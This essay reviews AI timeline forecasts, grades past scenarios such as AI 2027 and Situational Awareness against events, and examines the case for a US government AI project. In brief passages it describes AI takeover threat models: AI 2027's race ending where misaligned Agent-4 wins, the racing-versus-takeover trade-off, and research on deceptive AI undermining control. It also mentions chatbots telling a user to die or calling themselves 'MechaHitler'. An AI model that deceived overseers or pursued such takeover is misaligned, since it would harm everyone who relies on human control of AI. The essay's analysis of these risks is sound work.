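In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its separate models with a single one, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model first estimates when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding. It then estimates how soon AI will match the best researchers' "research taste" (their skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) and how fast progress will be once humans are no longer needed.

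With each uncertain number at its median, the old time-horizon method gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder on the accelerating curve, or September 2028 without the acceleration. The new model gave December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would help with research before it could do all the coding. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, so doubling the research effort in it doubled the rate of progress indefinitely. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and the computing power used by experiments added about another. New estimates, mostly about time horizons, added roughly one more. Only about 0.6 of a year came from slower progress than expected at the 80% success rate.

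So the date moved by five years mainly because the forecasters had thought harder about the problem. Another round of corrections could move it as much again, and nobody can know in advance whether the new date would be earlier or later.

The intelligence explosion also became less certain. In the old model, once AI had taken over AI research, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, if better research taste were the only source of progress, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, so the explosion would not sustain itself. More computing power can still keep it going, and in 38% of the simulations the doublings speed up even without more computing power. Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff speeds less than its timelines.

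The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), moved the forecasts earlier. The forecasts are for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to METR's faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

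Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The judgement may be good, but he based it on using the model rather than on METR's measurements.

The table shows the authors' median forecasts for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They reconstructed some of the early figures from old comments.

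| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's median forecast fell by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, while Kokotajlo's hardly changed. The two have worked from the same evidence and models since 2024 but were still about four years apart in April 2026, and much of that gap comes from a difference in judgement.

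### The August 2026 update

By August the group had become less comfortable with time horizons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

Their simple version assumes that the uplift above 1, or the extra speed engineers gain from AI, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that engineers already work twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. That is about 21 months from August 2026, so an automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

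The target is clearer than a time horizon, but people disagree about the starting point. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but employees may well overestimate how much their own company's product helps them. The same calculation gives spring 2029 if the true uplift in August was 1.2, and spring 2030 if it was 1.04.

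The group also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. He hadn't worked out the dates before choosing the inputs. Even so, one person with a view about the date chose the inputs for all three methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if three people had chosen the inputs independently. The group admits that it may have been biased without realising it.

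Overall, their dates became slightly earlier. They now also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a five-year government delay would not make the forecast wrong. A reader who wants to know when AGI will actually arrive has to add an estimate of any such delay. Halstead does not fully trust the model. It gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%.

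### Beyond the measured range

Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would soon have to stop measuring time horizons, because longer tasks cost more to design and test on people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated the horizon for a 50% success rate as 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the recent figures by up to 20%. By May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't give reliable figures above that.

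In Kokotajlo's forecast, an automated coder needs a time horizon of about 2,000 hours, or a year of work, at an 80% success rate. The longest horizon METR can measure is 16 hours, at the easier 50% rate, and reaching 2,000 hours from there takes about seven doublings. Whether growth is accelerating matters most between those two lengths, where nobody can currently settle the question by measurement.

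METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, a few years later than the AI Futures Model's. Its author suspects that current trends would produce extremely powerful AI in the 2030s even without the full automation of coding that makes progress so fast in the AI Futures Model. Both models' dates depend on current trends in computing power and algorithms continuing.

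People who don't start from these trends often give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, if AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

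The panel's definition is demanding, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's is at least as demanding, so definitions can't explain a gap of around 15 to 20 years. Part of the gap may exist because the panel allowed for regulation, wars and shortages. The institute also warns that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. The panel's date is therefore a poor reason to dismiss forecasts of the early 2030s, but it shows that many informed people remain unconvinced by the extrapolations behind *AI 2027*.

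## How past scenarios have compared with events

Besides dates for AGI, the scenarios make many claims about the years from 2022 to 2026. Several people, including some of the authors, have graded these claims.

### How to grade a story

A grader lists the scenario's claims, decides what would make each one true and by what date, and then looks up what happened. The order matters because someone who looks up the results first can pick whichever measure makes a claim count as true.

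Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, compared the first three years of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario with events. Some claims were precise, such as the prediction that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). Others would have been hard to get wrong, such as "The hype is building" in 2022. As Lifland told AXRP, a vague statement is more likely to be true, so a simple count of correct claims favors vague scenarios. Spicer therefore scored each claim for difficulty as well as correctness. Difficulty scores ranged from 1 for a claim that was already common knowledge to 5 for a prescient claim with no trend behind it.

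### *What 2026 Looks Like*

| Spicer's grade | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(The last column adds up the yearly figures. Spicer's printed totals for partly right and wrong claims are each one lower.)

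The share of claims that were completely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. A decline is expected when each year of a scenario builds on the one before.

Spicer was most impressed by the training-run figure and by the claim that AI companies in 2023 would earn enough to recover their training costs within about a year. Kokotajlo wrote both more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The worst misses were the predictions that hype would fade in 2024 as chatbots ran out of new users, and that new factories would end the chip shortage. Seven chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips of any use for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

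These grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland. Another grader might well disagree. Spicer counted the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the best predictions, but when Collier said that companies had trained some bigger models that year, Kokotajlo accepted that the prediction was a miss.

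Kokotajlo also got a good deal right about 2025 and 2026. He expected companies to stop boasting about the size of their models and instead let them work for longer before answering, and he expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He thought companies would achieve this by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used maths, coding and web research problems instead.

Kokotajlo's biggest error was political. In his story, AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet until American liberals and conservatives use separate technology by 2026. He told Collier that he had basically got this wrong, though he added that covert influence is hard to measure and might be larger than it looks. Spicer also had the impression that the technical claims held up better than those about society, and that the technical claims tended to underestimate what AI could do.

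### The pace of *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own later scenario in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For claims with numbers, they estimated the pace of events relative to the scenario, where 100% means events are keeping up and 50% means they are moving half as fast. A pace is more informative than a hit-or-miss grade when a predicted event arrives late.

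In the story, a leading AI company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and reached $500 billion in October, about six months later. Events therefore moved at between a third and a half of the scenario's pace, and the authors put the figure at 44%.

A February 2026 review of AI 2027 concluded that overall progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and applied that pace to the rest of the scenario. In the scenario, AI begins to take over AI research at the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves this step to the end of 2027.

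The 65% is an average across five categories of prediction. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, but averaging by category gives them only a fifth of the weight. The authors chose this method because they care less about how much computing power companies have than about what it lets AI do. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

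The choice of baseline can matter just as much. AI time horizons, as measured by METR, grew at 104% of the pace in a typical simulation from the scenario's model, but at only 66% of the pace in the mistaken graph shared at publication.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast. The estimate rose partly because revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted and company valuations had nearly caught up with its predictions. But the group had also changed its scoring. It dropped the predictions about mid-2025 tests, including one that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85%; the best model reached 74.5%. It also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace. The move from 65% to 75% is therefore poor evidence that AI sped up in between.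 To show that, the group would have to score both dates by the same method.

Most of the story's descriptions of 2025 were accurate too, though some were easy to predict. Much as the story said, AI agents were expensive, useful to programmers and unreliable at errands. Its account of how companies write down rules for their models' behaviour was already true at publication, as the authors admit. They found it harder to judge their prediction that there would be no more incidents as extreme as the one in which Google's Gemini told a user to die. In 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". The authors left the prediction unresolved because it excluded behaviour that users had encouraged, and users had played some part in this case.

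### The revenue prediction

In *AI 2027*, the leading company, OpenBrain, has $35 billion of revenue in 2026. News reports about OpenAI usually give an annualised run rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In a fast-growing company, this can be much higher than revenue for the year. If monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 billion in January to $5 billion in December, the company takes in $36 billion over the year, but its run rate in December is $60 billion.

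OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion that AI 2027 gives its fictional company, OpenBrain. The Business Times put OpenAI's run rate above $40 billion in August 2026, and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported almost $70 billion. That last figure should be compared with the $55 billion run rate that OpenBrain reaches at the end of 2026.

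The reports also allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's revenue for 2026. If its run rate grew smoothly from $20 billion in January to $40 billion in mid-August and then stopped growing, OpenAI would earn about $33 billion that year. If the run rate instead reached $70 billion by the end of September and stayed there, the total would be about $43 billion. The prediction therefore looks about right or somewhat low, even if the September report is wrong.

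This is one of the scenario's best results, since other forecasters did worse. According to the authors, respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

It is less clear what revenue shows about AI's abilities. Commenting on a critical review of the scenario in the newsletter Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo argued that revenue is "pretty directly related" to those abilities. The newsletter's author replied that AI companies earn a great deal for such a young industry, but much less than one would expect if their models were as useful as the test scores suggest. Both can be true, because customers wouldn't pay these sums for something useless, but a company can raise its revenue by finding more customers for a model that hasn't improved.

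### The research multiplier

The AI R&D progress multiplier matters more to the plot, and *AI 2027* puts it at 1.5 for early 2026. The figure covers everything that takes up researchers' time, including waiting for experiments to finish.

Companies tend to report how much AI speeds up coding, which is only part of this work. In Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, heavy users of its coding tool reported a median speed-up of 1.25 with a model from September 2025. The median was 2 in a survey published by February 2026, and the average was 4 in April. These figures can't be compared directly with the 1.5.

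Suppose coding takes 40% of the time in a research project, and AI speeds up nothing else. If coding becomes twice as fast, the project takes 80% as long, which gives a multiplier of 1.25. If coding becomes four times as fast, the multiplier is 1.43, and even instant coding would raise it only to 1.67. The 40% is a made-up figure, but the work that AI doesn't speed up always limits the overall gain. This explains how employees can report a fourfold speed-up while research as a whole goes less than one and a half times as fast.

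On these assumptions, the prediction of 1.5 for early 2026 was too high, though Anthropic may have come close to it a few months later if employees judged their own speed correctly. In a METR trial with tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took longer when allowed to use AI.

The authors agree that they were too optimistic here, and their February grading put progress on this measure at 17% of the predicted pace. *Second Thoughts* first took this to mean that AI was helping with research only 17% as much as predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was so low mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in April 2025. The AI Futures Project explains that they made that estimate before METR's trial came out.

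Suppose a forecast estimated the multiplier at 1.3 and predicted it would reach 1.6 a year later, but it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.35. That increase of 0.25 is 83% of the predicted 0.3. Measured from the mistaken starting estimate of 1.3, however, the increase is only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted increase.

Their reply is fair, and the newsletter's author corrected the post. But in the scenario, AI can take over research only once the multiplier reaches a certain level, and a lower start delays that even if the growth rate was right. They estimate that AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally thought it was in April, which puts this part of the scenario about eight months behind.

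### *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's essays make more political claims than either of Kokotajlo's scenarios. In *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) graded them against the evidence available in March 2026. Harris wrote the instructions, used Anthropic's model Claude for most of the analysis and Google's Gemini for two critiques of it, and edited the result.

| Prediction | Kind | Grade in March 2026 |
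|---|---|---|
| Investment in data centres and more efficient algorithms | Technical | Ahead of the prediction |
| Scores on tests of AI | Technical | Broadly as predicted, without the shocking leap he described |
| AI that can work like a remote colleague | Technical | Not yet, but the deadline is 2027 |
| AI revenue at a run rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 | Commercial | Behind, at $60 billion on the most generous count |
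| A US government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028 | Political | Government response behind, but the deadline has not passed |
| Growing rivalry between the United States and China | Political | Mostly right |
| American companies keep their lead as open models fall away | Technical and political | Wrong |

The grade for the revenue prediction depends on whether its $100 billion figure meant one company or the whole industry, which shows why a forecast should define its measure. In the summer of 2026, press reports put Anthropic's revenue run rate above $65 billion and OpenAI's above $40 billion. Together they passed $100 billion only weeks after the deadline, so the prediction was nearly right for the industry. It was wrong for a single company, since neither had reached $100 billion alone.

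The political grades are harder to trust. Harris's first version said little about China, and added a section only after a reader pointed out that the essays' argument depends on an arms race. Claude then gave Aschenbrenner credit for predicting that the Chinese leadership would "wake up" to AI. Five months later the AI Futures Project reached the opposite verdict on the chapter of *AI 2027* called "China Wakes Up", because China had apparently not merged its AI projects or made a national priority of acquiring computing power. Both verdicts are defensible. Aschenbrenner gets credit for a general trend, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors named particular decisions that the Chinese government would take. (Whether China is racing at all is a separate dispute.)

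Aschenbrenner's failed prediction about open models, which anyone can download, also bears on his case for secrecy. He wanted the United States to guard its companies' secrets so that it could keep a lasting lead. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026) found that the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leading closed ones. If rivals can download something nearly as good a few months later, secrecy gains the United States much less time than he assumed. A reader objected that the very best models are still closed and that investors clearly value the lead. Edison accepted part of this objection, and had already said that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the verdict.

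Edison also relied heavily on Claude. AI can search for evidence much faster than a person, but its judgement needs checking. When Spicer had OpenAI's o3-mini grade Kokotajlo's predictions, its correctness scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.75 on a 0-to-2 scale. That model was older and couldn't search the web, so newer models may do much better.

### From early claims to later ones

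*AI 2027* has been fairly accurate about 2025 and early 2026, but its most important claims concern 2027 and after. One commenter on *Second Thoughts* complained that the scenario is two stories, one in which things carry on much as before and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. The accuracy of the first story is evidence for the second only if alternatives to the second would have got the first wrong.

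Suppose a reader gives the scenario's view of an intelligence explosion a 20% chance and a slower view an 80% chance. If the events of 2025 were 70% likely under the explosive view and 60% likely under the slower view, the reader should now give the explosive view about a 23% chance. If those events had been only 20% likely under the slower view, the figure would be about 47%.

*Second Thoughts* argues that the two views make much the same predictions until AI is very powerful. Lifland expects useful evidence before then, though he worries that people won't notice it. Some probably exists, but test scores are a poor place to look. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still put human-level AI far in the future, because they doubt that the tests measure what matters. The research multiplier separates the views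 much better, since an intelligence explosion requires it to keep rising. Among the measures tied to AI's abilities, however, it has the worst data, and it is also the one on which *AI 2027*'s forecasts are furthest behind schedule.

A forecast can also predict some inputs well and still get the date wrong. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander on an older model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. According to Alexander, she predicted spending and the price of computing power quite well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 14-fold improvement and the second a 59,000-fold one. The error made AI look further away than it was.

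The theft of Agent-2, the committee's vote and the AI takeover depend on causes mostly unrelated to trends in computing power. The closest test so far is the scenarios' record on politics, which is worse. The divided internet that Kokotajlo predicted never appeared, and China had not begun the nationalisation that *AI 2027* scheduled for mid-2026. That decision may be late, and it is only one case, but it is the first big government choice in the plot, and later ones build on it.

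A wrong prediction does not always make a scenario's plot less likely. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has reached security level 3 by mid-2026, and China still steals its model. In August the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet reached that level, partly because they weren't secure against AI agents. A real theft might therefore be easier than the fictional one.

There is hardly any record against which to check the claims about misalignment. Forecasters can compare a predicted revenue figure with a company's accounts, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model shares its developers' goals, so a scenario could be right about every data centre and still be wrong about Agent-4's goals.

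### Choosing forecasters by their record

Many people took *AI 2027* seriously because *What 2026 Looks Like* had predicted events well. When Collier asked how much that record should count, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He noted that *AI 2027* covers a shorter period but much more technological change. The earlier scenario goes from text predictors to chatbots to agents, while the later one also includes an intelligence explosion.

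Readers also have to allow for the forecasters they never hear about. If 200 people each publish a forecast that has a 2% chance of looking brilliant through luck alone, about four will look brilliant. *2025 in AI predictions* lists some predictions that did not come true. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Had either prediction come true, the person who made it would now have an impressive record.

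Luck is a weaker explanation in Kokotajlo's case than in theirs. In 2021, very few people wrote a detailed, year-by-year story about AI, and getting 19 of 35 claims right by chance is much harder than getting one right. Several of the claims were easy, though, and many assumed that companies would keep building larger models and find customers for them. Once that assumption held, many of those claims were likely to come true.

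*AI 2027* is a fairer test of its lead author because readers had singled him out before its results came in. The test would be fairer still if someone outside the project set the measures for 2027 now, starting with the multiplier and government actions, and later graded them without consulting the authors.

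## The case for treating superintelligence as a national security matter

Aschenbrenner's predictions about governments have come out worse than his predictions about data centres. But he also argues that the American government should take control of advanced AI, and that argument could be sound even if no president ever acts on it. *Situational Awareness* spreads it over several chapters, which come down to five premises and a conclusion:

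1. Superintelligence may arrive within a few years.
2. The first country to have it will gain a decisive military advantage.
3. China can catch up, by building its own systems or stealing American ones.
4. An authoritarian lead would be worse than the dangers of moving fast.
5. Private companies can't protect superintelligence from spies or govern its use.
6. The US government must therefore take charge, and a coalition of democracies must stay ahead.

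Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction. He expects a government project, which he calls "The Project", by 2027 or 2028 whether or not it is a good idea. But he also calls it the only sane option, so readers can fairly ask whether his premises support that recommendation.

### If the date is wrong

The evidence for an early date is contested. Kannegieter (2024) soon disputed Aschenbrenner's version of it in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article in Lawfare, which covers national security law. He argued that language models could not reason, that they invented facts, and that developers might run out of good training data. He cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and humans averaged 84%. The puzzle evidence is now much weaker, because in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the same series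 of puzzles.

His warning about the consequences of a mistake has held up better. Leaders who think that a struggle for national survival will be over in three years can justify almost anything to win it. Kannegieter gives the example of the domino theory, the Cold War belief that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours. That belief led the United States to support coups in Latin America and fight in Vietnam. If AGI were ten years further away, researchers could use the time to work on safety, and governments could use it to build some trust.

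Waiting for proof is also risky. *Situational Awareness* notes that Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but the full American effort began only in December 1941. In the meantime, the physicist Enrico Fermi received $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money. If a government starts as late with AI, spies might already have taken everything worth protecting.

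The two sides are partly talking about different measures. Better protection against theft would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2040. Taking over the companies, shutting out foreign researchers or banning some large models would do a lot of damage if the date were wrong. Kannegieter's objection applies mainly to these more drastic measures.

### From a lead to a military advantage

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology that was 20 to 30 years more advanced, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

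He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's advantage over Iraq. A two-month lead would be worth less than two years of ordinary progress. *Situational Awareness* still says a lead of a few months could plausibly be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, partly because the first superintelligences might disable an enemy's forces by hacking.

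The coalition, though, had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. Aschenbrenner's best answer to this objection is hacking, because software can be produced without factories. Many of his other examples, such as billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors, need an industrial boom first, and a rival would probably notice the factories being built.

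Nuclear weapons make the premise harder to defend. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with superintelligence could find its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage them with mouse-sized drones, and shoot down any remaining missiles. But deterrence can survive an attack that destroys nearly all of a country's weapons. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 300 is only about 5%. To raise it to 95%, the attacker would need about a 99.98% chance against each weapon, and its leaders would have to trust that figure without having tried the attack.

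Nuclear weapons might not fail independently, since one flaw in a command system could disable all of them at once. Nobody can rule out that an AI much smarter than any human could cause such a failure. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, leaves open whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive abilities to more actors.

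*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage that AI could give, "subnuclear dominance" and a "strategic monopoly". A cyberweapon that could wreck a country's power grid and communications would give its owner subnuclear dominance, but the victim could still fire its nuclear missiles. A strategic monopoly would leave every rival at the owner's mercy. The premise that AI could give subnuclear dominance is easier to accept, and it would be reason enough for governments to care who leads in AI. Aschenbrenner's claim that the free world's survival is at stake requires something closer to a strategic monopoly.

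### China's two routes

In 2024 Chinese factories could make chips with a 7-nanometre process, the one used for Nvidia's A100. Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's chips gave a half to a third of the performance per dollar of equivalent Nvidia chips. This gap may matter less than it seems, because Nvidia's prices include a large profit. By the figures in *Situational Awareness*, manufacturing makes up less than 20% of a chip's price and chips make up 50–60% of a data centre's cost, so manufacturing is at most about 12% of the total. If manufacturing cost China three times as much, the data centre would cost at most about 24% more.

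China also builds power stations much faster than the United States. In a decade it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would.

This calculation covers the price of chips but not how many China can make, which Aschenbrenner called a critical open question. Export controls have not stopped Chinese engineers altogether. According to Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), China has more of the world's fastest computers than any other country and reached that position using domestically designed chips. But a few scientific supercomputers need far fewer chips than an AI industry does.

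Theft would require less of Chinese industry. Aschenbrenner thinks that a spy could pass on the key algorithms in a one-hour call, and that Chinese engineers already know enough about large training runs to use them. If a spy stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion without having to train the model itself. The risk of theft is the best support for the third premise.

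It shows what China could do if its leaders wanted to. CNAS looks at their intentions and finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese developers as it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so. Aschenbrenner says only that the United States should operate "under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese effort. That assumption is reasonable for deciding how well to guard a laboratory, but it is a poor basis for rejecting a treaty, because a China that is less committed to AGI would have less reason to cheat.

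### Dictatorship or haste

Dictators today depend on soldiers and police who might refuse to obey. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner fears that obedient robots, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection would end this dependence and make a dictatorship permanent. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. This reasoning is more persuasive than an appeal to patriotism, though it counts equally against a permanent American regime.

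Doubts that Chinese dominance would be so bad are a weak reason to risk it. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively suggests that a Communist Party with superintelligence might allow somewhat more personal freedom than it does now. Its author is far from confident, since authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when nobody threatened it.

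The fourth premise is more vulnerable because a race has a third possible result, in which no government controls the AI. Suppose racing cuts the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 20%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing achieves nothing. Aschenbrenner replies that a long lead would make a takeover less likely, though he could also argue that a permanent dictatorship is worse.

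With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to study its AIs and still be 18 months ahead, whereas a two-month lead would be too short for such a pause. Aschenbrenner calls this the ability to "cash in" part of the lead, and it should appeal to anyone who wants AI companies to go slowly.

The United States would first need such a lead. Edison's 2026 scorecard put the best Chinese open models three to six months behind the leading closed ones, so a six-month pause could have used up the whole lead. American leaders would also have to be willing to give up their lead, and they will want to keep every month of it if they believe falling behind means the end of freedom.

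### Who would run the project

Aschenbrenner says he would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in an industry, but working at an AI company changed his mind about this one. He doubts a company could protect model weights from Chinese intelligence without the state, because that would require strict vetting, constant monitoring and physically guarded data centres. He doesn't want a chief executive to command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world, and he worries that a company that paused for safety could lose to one that didn't.

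In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines the Project as a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government. The companies would work with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, so researchers would not have to become soldiers. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would fund the work. He suggests that the Senate confirm the leading officials, to avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice president did not know about.

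A state project would have its own dangers. It would put the most capable AI under one chain of command, and secrecy would mean fewer outsiders could notice if something went wrong. *Situational Awareness* answers that the American military could already seize power, but that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for centuries.

But Aschenbrenner's own account of dictatorship undermines this answer. He warns that a ruler with a robot army would no longer need to fear disobedience. An American president with the same army wouldn't need to fear it either, and a general's refusal would matter much less. Moving the AIs from a company to the government would not make the project safe unless its designers also built restraints into the AIs, for instance by making them refuse illegal orders from anyone.

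Aschenbrenner also admits that he isn't confident the government would be competent. Dubach adds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the proposal relies on AI remaining controllable, and that research on deceptive behaviour by AI systems has weakened the case for optimism about this. The government has also loosened export controls and pursued commercial deals, which is not what Aschenbrenner expected from a government beginning to recognise the danger. The fifth premise is therefore a good argument for government help with security and for legal limits on company executives, but a weaker one for a single national project.

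### What a losing rival would do

Aschenbrenner wants to negotiate with China only once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in other countries' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects.

He calls an earlier treaty fanciful. Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. With superintelligence, however, a few months of cheating might be decisive. Plan A would have both sides inspect the chips, which was not part of the treaty he dismissed.

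Aschenbrenner's timing has a serious problem, because China's leaders would have the most to gain from attacking American data centres just when they realise that they are about to lose. *Situational Awareness* concedes that the incentives for first strikes "will be tremendous", and he hopes that a generous offer would prevent one. But an offer from a country about to become unbeatable is hard to trust, because nobody could make that country keep its promises afterwards.

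Fear of a rising rival doesn't always lead to an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. But a leader might find it much easier to approve an untraceable cyberattack, and the other side might retaliate with something worse.

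### The same facts in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* includes nearly all the elements of Aschenbrenner's argument, such as an intelligence explosion, a narrow US lead, Chinese spies and a worried Defense Department. In its race ending, these elements help misaligned AI win.

In *AI 2027*, China starts with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, made up of smuggled Taiwanese chips, older chips, and domestic chips about three years behind. By August 2027, China's DeepCent has 10%, America's OpenBrain has 20%, and American companies together have 70%. Both sides feel unsafe despite the American lead. Because China is so far behind in chips, its leaders rely on theft and consider invading Taiwan. The model they steal keeps DeepCent close enough to frighten the Americans.

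Each American response makes it harder to slow down. When officials learn how well Agent-2 can hack, the administration moves AI from fifth to second among its priorities. After the theft, soldiers and intelligence officers join OpenBrain's security team. OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department then requires security clearances, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because managers fear they will talk to the press. The tighter security is a reasonable defence against spies, but it also removes some of the people most likely to object to Agent-4.

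In August, Chinese diplomats propose an arms control treaty without success. The White House wants to extend its lead instead, and asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres in case that lead is threatened. A month later, OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to pause Agent-4 because DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the US lead over China grows from two months to three, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Earlier, the lead was too short to allow a pause, and now they see no need for one. Aschenbrenner would want a two-year lead, but leaders could still make the same two excuses for not pausing.

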